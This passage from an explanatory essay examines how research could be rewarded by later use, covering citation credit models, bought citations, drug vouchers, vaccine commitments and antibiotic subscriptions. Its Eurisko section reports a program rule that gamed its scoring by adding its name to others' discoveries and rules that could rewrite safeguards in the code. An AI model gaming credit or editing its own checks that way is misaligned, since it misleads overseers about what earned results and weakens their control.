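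In both versions, questions lie along a line, and neighbouring questions have similar answers. Two known answers therefore help people guess the answers between them, though the guesses are poorest in the middle. A researcher can extend knowledge beyond the last known answer or fill a gap between two known ones. A very short extension adds little, while one that goes too far leaves a gap in which the guesses are too vague to act on, so a discovery is most valuable at an intermediate distance from the last known answer.

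If we measure distance in units such that people will act on a guess if its variance is below 1, the best extension is 3 units long and adds 1.5 to the value of knowledge. Filling a gap of 4 units at its midpoint adds 1.33, so society would prefer the extension.

With citation credit, people who use a guess between two known answers cite both, and the new author gets a share α of the value of that use. People working beyond the last known answer cite only that answer, and its author gets full credit, worth 0.5.

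| | Extending knowledge | Filling the gap | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added for society | 1.50 | 1.33 | Extend |
| Author's credit, α = 20% | 0.80 | 0.53 | Extend |
| Author's credit, α = 50% | 1.25 | 1.33 | Fill |
| Author's credit, α = 80% | 1.70 | 2.13 | Fill |

When α is below 3/7, or about 43%, researchers always extend knowledge, which is best for society. When α is 2/3 or more, even if the first researcher extends knowledge, the next one goes back to fill the gap this creates.

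Generous sharing favours gap-filling because authors get credit for all the use of their work, including use that would have happened without it. In the example, people were already getting 1.33 of value from the gap. After a new author fills it, people get 2.67, and that author shares in the whole amount.

Credit for an extension is also distorted, because it includes 0.5 for use beyond the last known answer. An earlier author received that 0.5 before the extension, so it rewards the new author for something society already had. Without this transfer, the researcher in the example would fill the gap whatever the value of α. Low sharing thus leads to the right choice because one distortion offsets another, which is a fragile basis for designing a citation system.

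Gans's result also covers only gaps of up to 4 units and ignores the cost of research. When a gap is longer than about 4.3 units, filling it is worth more to society than extending knowledge. Carnehl and Schneider's case for research far beyond current knowledge depends on research being costly. To get such research, even a funder that could cover the whole cost has to promise a reward for success.

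Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen argue that citations have pushed scientists toward incremental work in popular fields, since early work on a new idea attracts few citations. The Roots of Progress' *Stagnation, scientific incentives, and funding models* finds this interesting but notes that the evidence for it is mostly historical anecdotes. Citations also record use only by people who write papers, so they usually miss a doctor who changes a treatment because of a trial.

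Researchers can also fake later use. For *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), a team invented a scientist and bought 50 citations for the profile, which arrived within weeks for a fairly small fee. The team also analysed more than 1.6 million profiles and found real authors whose citation counts showed signs of manipulation.

Clarivate, which indexes scientific papers, publishes a yearly list of highly cited researchers. According to Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers* (2025), the company excluded 500 people over integrity concerns in 2022, 1,000 in 2023, more than 2,000 in 2024 and 2,400 in 2025. It dropped mathematics from the list for two years, partly because of citation manipulation. The 2025 list named 6,868 people, so the company excluded about one person for every three it honoured. Some of the rise reflects stricter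 screening, and not all exclusions involve citations. Clarivate excluded 432 of the 2,400 people in 2025 for publishing implausibly many papers.

Better measures can make gaming harder. Some give more weight to citations from respected journals or ignore citations within a single journal. *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals* (2026) proposes looking for unusually closed networks of authors, which simple counts can miss. Clarivate (2026) still filters its list for excessive self-citation and odd citation patterns. But people lose nothing by giving a citation, so friends can trade them and businesses can sell them.

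### Eurisko and the bucket brigade

The same problem arose in a computer program in the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko searched for new concepts and for new rules to guide its own search. Each rule had a score called its worth, which rose when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery. One of the first rules Eurisko invented soon had almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, the high-scoring rule added its own name to the list of discoverers.

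The discoveries were real but falsely credited. Safeguards were hard to add because the rules could change Eurisko's code, including the safeguards. Lenat finally put a small part of the code where no rule could alter it.

John Holland's bucket brigade, from the same period, makes false credit harder to obtain because each payment comes out of the payer's own account. Holland designed it for programs made up of many simple rules. Each rule responds to a particular message by posting another message or taking an action. Rules compete to act by bidding a fraction of their "strength". The winner pays its bid to whichever rule posted the message it responded to, and keeps any reward its action earns from the outside world.

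Suppose rule A sets up rule B, B sets up rule C, and C earns a reward of 50. All three start with a strength of 100 and bid 10% of it. On the first run, A pays 10 to start the chain, B pays 10 to A, and C pays 10 to B and earns 50.

| Strength | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After 1 run | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| After 2 runs | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| After 3 runs | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
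| In the long run | 500 | 500 | 500 |

C is stronger after the first run, so it pays B 14 instead of 10 on the second. This makes B stronger, so B pays A more on the third. Nobody has to work out how much A contributed to the final reward. A rule that acts without preparing anything useful pays its bid, receives nothing and grows weaker.

The Eurisko trick wouldn't work here, because a rule can't make another rule pay it by adding its name to a list. A weaker version is still possible, since two rules that post the same message share the payment. A rule can therefore take part of a useful rule's payment by copying its message.

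The main weakness is that credit travels slowly along the chain. In the example, C's strength gets halfway from 100 to 500 in seven runs, but A's takes 27. In a chain of ten rules, the first would take 97 runs. Its strength would not rise at all until the tenth run, and then by only 0.00000004. These figures assume the chain runs without interruption. In practice, a rule near the start has to win its auctions while still weak, and if it loses, the chain breaks and no credit arrives. Holland suggested adding a rule that stays active from the beginning of a chain to the end, so that it can receive the reward and pass credit directly to the early rules.

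### Paying for approval or for doses

Long delays are also a problem in medicine, where patients may not benefit from a discovery until decades later. One solution is to pay when a regulator approves a drug. In 2007 the US Congress created the priority review voucher to encourage treatments for neglected tropical diseases. A company that wins approval for such a drug gets a voucher that cuts the regulator's target time for reviewing another drug from ten months to six. The company can use the voucher or sell it. For a drug that sells $1 billion a year, four extra months on the market are worth about $330 million in sales.

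In March 2014 the regulator approved miltefosine, a drug for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis. Knight Therapeutics, a Canadian company that had recently acquired the drug, received the voucher and sold it to Gilead that November for $125 million. But India had approved miltefosine in 2002, five years before the scheme existed, and public bodies had helped pay for its development. The law didn't require Knight to supply the drug to patients in poor countries, and Médecins Sans Frontières complained that it remained expensive and hard to obtain there. Like China's patent subsidies, the voucher rewarded official approval regardless of later use.

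Supporters reply that the scheme costs taxpayers little and that the money comes early, when small developers need it. For example, an investment fund put $13 million into work on moxidectin, a treatment for river blindness, by the non-profit Medicines Development for Global Health, partly because approval would bring a voucher. The non-profit won US approval for the drug in 2018. Miltefosine also became available to American patients.

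The evidence that vouchers lead to new drugs is weak. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office found few studies of their effect on drug development, and those it found showed little or no effect. Drug developers have an interest in keeping the scheme, and all seven that the office interviewed said vouchers had influenced their decisions, but only one called them pivotal.

In 2017, Congress partly closed the miltefosine loophole by requiring at least one new clinical study by the applicant. It still doesn't require the applicant to supply the drug. The tropical disease voucher has no end date. A similar voucher for rare childhood diseases lapsed in December 2024. In February 2026, Congress revived it until September 2029.

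In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of fatal pneumonia in children. Manufacturers promised to supply poorer countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, the donors added $3.50 to the price of early doses. Each company's share of the $1.5 billion depended on how much of the annual target of 200 million doses it promised to supply.

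GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in their first contracts, 15% of the target. That share entitled each company to $225 million, enough to top up the price of about 64 million of its 300 million doses. Apart from a limited purchase guarantee in the first three years, a company earned money only from doses that countries ordered and it delivered.

Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder report that by 2020 more than 150 million children had received the vaccine, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. They had worked on the theory behind such commitments, so they are not neutral. But they also point out that the vaccine spread through poorer countries faster than the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. The comparison is useful, though it involves only two vaccines.

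The first two vaccines were almost finished when the donors signed. The commitment therefore paid mainly for factories and supply, and critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières thought it overpaid two rich companies. A third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, joined the scheme in 2020 at $2 a dose. New contracts ended that year. The scheme is good evidence that paying per dose can get an existing vaccine to children, but much weaker evidence that the same promise would persuade companies to begin research.

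### When more use does harm

Payment per dose suits vaccines because each dose usually does some good. But heavier use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, so doctors reserve new antibiotics for infections that older drugs can't cure. An inventor paid per course of treatment either sells very little or has a reason to encourage overuse.

Suppose a new antibiotic sells for £500 a course and 2,000 patients a year need it. If the company sells only to them, it earns £1 million a year. To earn £10 million, it has to sell 20,000 courses, 18,000 of them to patients who could have taken an older drug.

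Achaogen, an American company, developed an antibiotic for resistant infections, as public health officials wanted. US regulators approved it in June 2018. Sales of the drug that year were less than $1 million, and the company filed for bankruptcy in April 2019.

The National Health Service in England instead pays a fixed subscription. Since July 2022, it has paid up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, one from Pfizer and one from Shionogi, under contracts that can last ten years. The fee doesn't depend on how much of the drug hospitals use, so the companies have no financial reason to promote extra use. The contracts require them to keep the drugs available and to help prevent misuse.

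The fee still depends on an estimate of how useful the drug is, including the benefit of having it in reserve for an outbreak, which is hard to measure. Academics who assessed the two drugs for the health service produced wide ranges, and the committee that advised on the fees settled on values several times higher. If the fee is set too high, companies are paid for drugs that patients hardly need, as they can be under a discovery reward.

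The first contracts secured the two drugs for patients, and in 2024 the government opened a permanent scheme for the whole UK, with fees from £5 million to £20 million a year. It is too early to say whether subscriptions lead companies to develop new antibiotics, partly because both of the first drugs were already on the market. The UK is also a small part of the world market. Estimates of the global reward needed for each new antibiotic run from about $2 billion to more than $4 billion, and a fee of £10 million a year for ten years would cover a few percent of that. A larger American subscription scheme, the PASTEUR Act, had not passed Congress by the end of 2025.

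### Delay, shared credit and risk

A reward that depends on use may arrive many years after the work. A company that discounts future income by 10% a year values £100 in 15 years at £24 today. A researcher on a three-year contract may ignore such a reward entirely.

It is also hard to decide how much of the benefit each discoverer should get. Suppose a treatment worth 100 requires three discoveries. Each discoverer can truthfully say that the whole 100 depended on them, but paying all three in full would cost 300. If they share the 100 equally, each gets about 33. A discoverer facing costs of 40 would not do the work, so the treatment would never exist. Aidan Hollis and Thomas Pogge have proposed a Health Impact Fund that would pay drug companies for measured improvements in health. Its assessors would also have to separate a drug's effect from that of the clinics that deliver it.

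Most searches fail, and a company or laboratory that is paid only for later use bears the whole loss when they do. Large companies can spread this risk over many projects, but a small laboratory may not survive one failure. Even if its search succeeds, the discovery may go unused for reasons outside its control, such as a hospital's budget.

Mixed schemes deal with delay and risk by paying part of the cost at the start and the rest after use. Suppose a company's project costs 10 and has a 20% chance of success. If it succeeds, society gains 100 in ten years. The government discounts by 3% a year, so the expected benefit is worth about 15 today. The company discounts by 10% a year and needs to break even on average.

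| | Grant now | Reward on successful use in 10 years | Expected cost to the government, in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use reward only | 0 | 130 | 19.3 |
| Mixed scheme | 8 | 26 | 11.9 |
| Grant only | 10 | 0 | 10.0 |

The use reward alone costs more than the benefit is worth, because the company charges a lot for waiting. The grant alone is cheapest, but it gives the company no reason to make sure anyone uses the result. The mixed scheme costs less than the benefit and still leaves 26 that the company earns only if people use the discovery. But someone could take the 8 and do little work, so the government has to choose recipients carefully and check on them.

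Carnehl and Schneider reach a related conclusion in their model, where even a funder who cares only about immediate benefits combines help with research costs and rewards for success. The Serum Institute's vaccine received both kinds of support, since the Gates Foundation helped fund its development before the advance market commitment paid for doses. Sweden tried another combination for antibiotics. In a pilot that began in 2020, it guaranteed companies a minimum yearly income from certain drugs and made up the difference if hospitals bought less. Companies still earned more by selling more once sales passed the minimum.

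Investors could also take on some of the waiting and the risk. The Roots of Progress points out that people who back a new company early get a relatively large share of it for a small investment, so one great success can pay for many failures. A science funder could promise to pay later for useful discoveries and let early backers buy a share of that payment. The scientist would have money right away, and the backers would have a reason to look for research that people will eventually use. But the backers would need to trust the funder to pay many years later, and to agree with it beforehand on how it will measure use.
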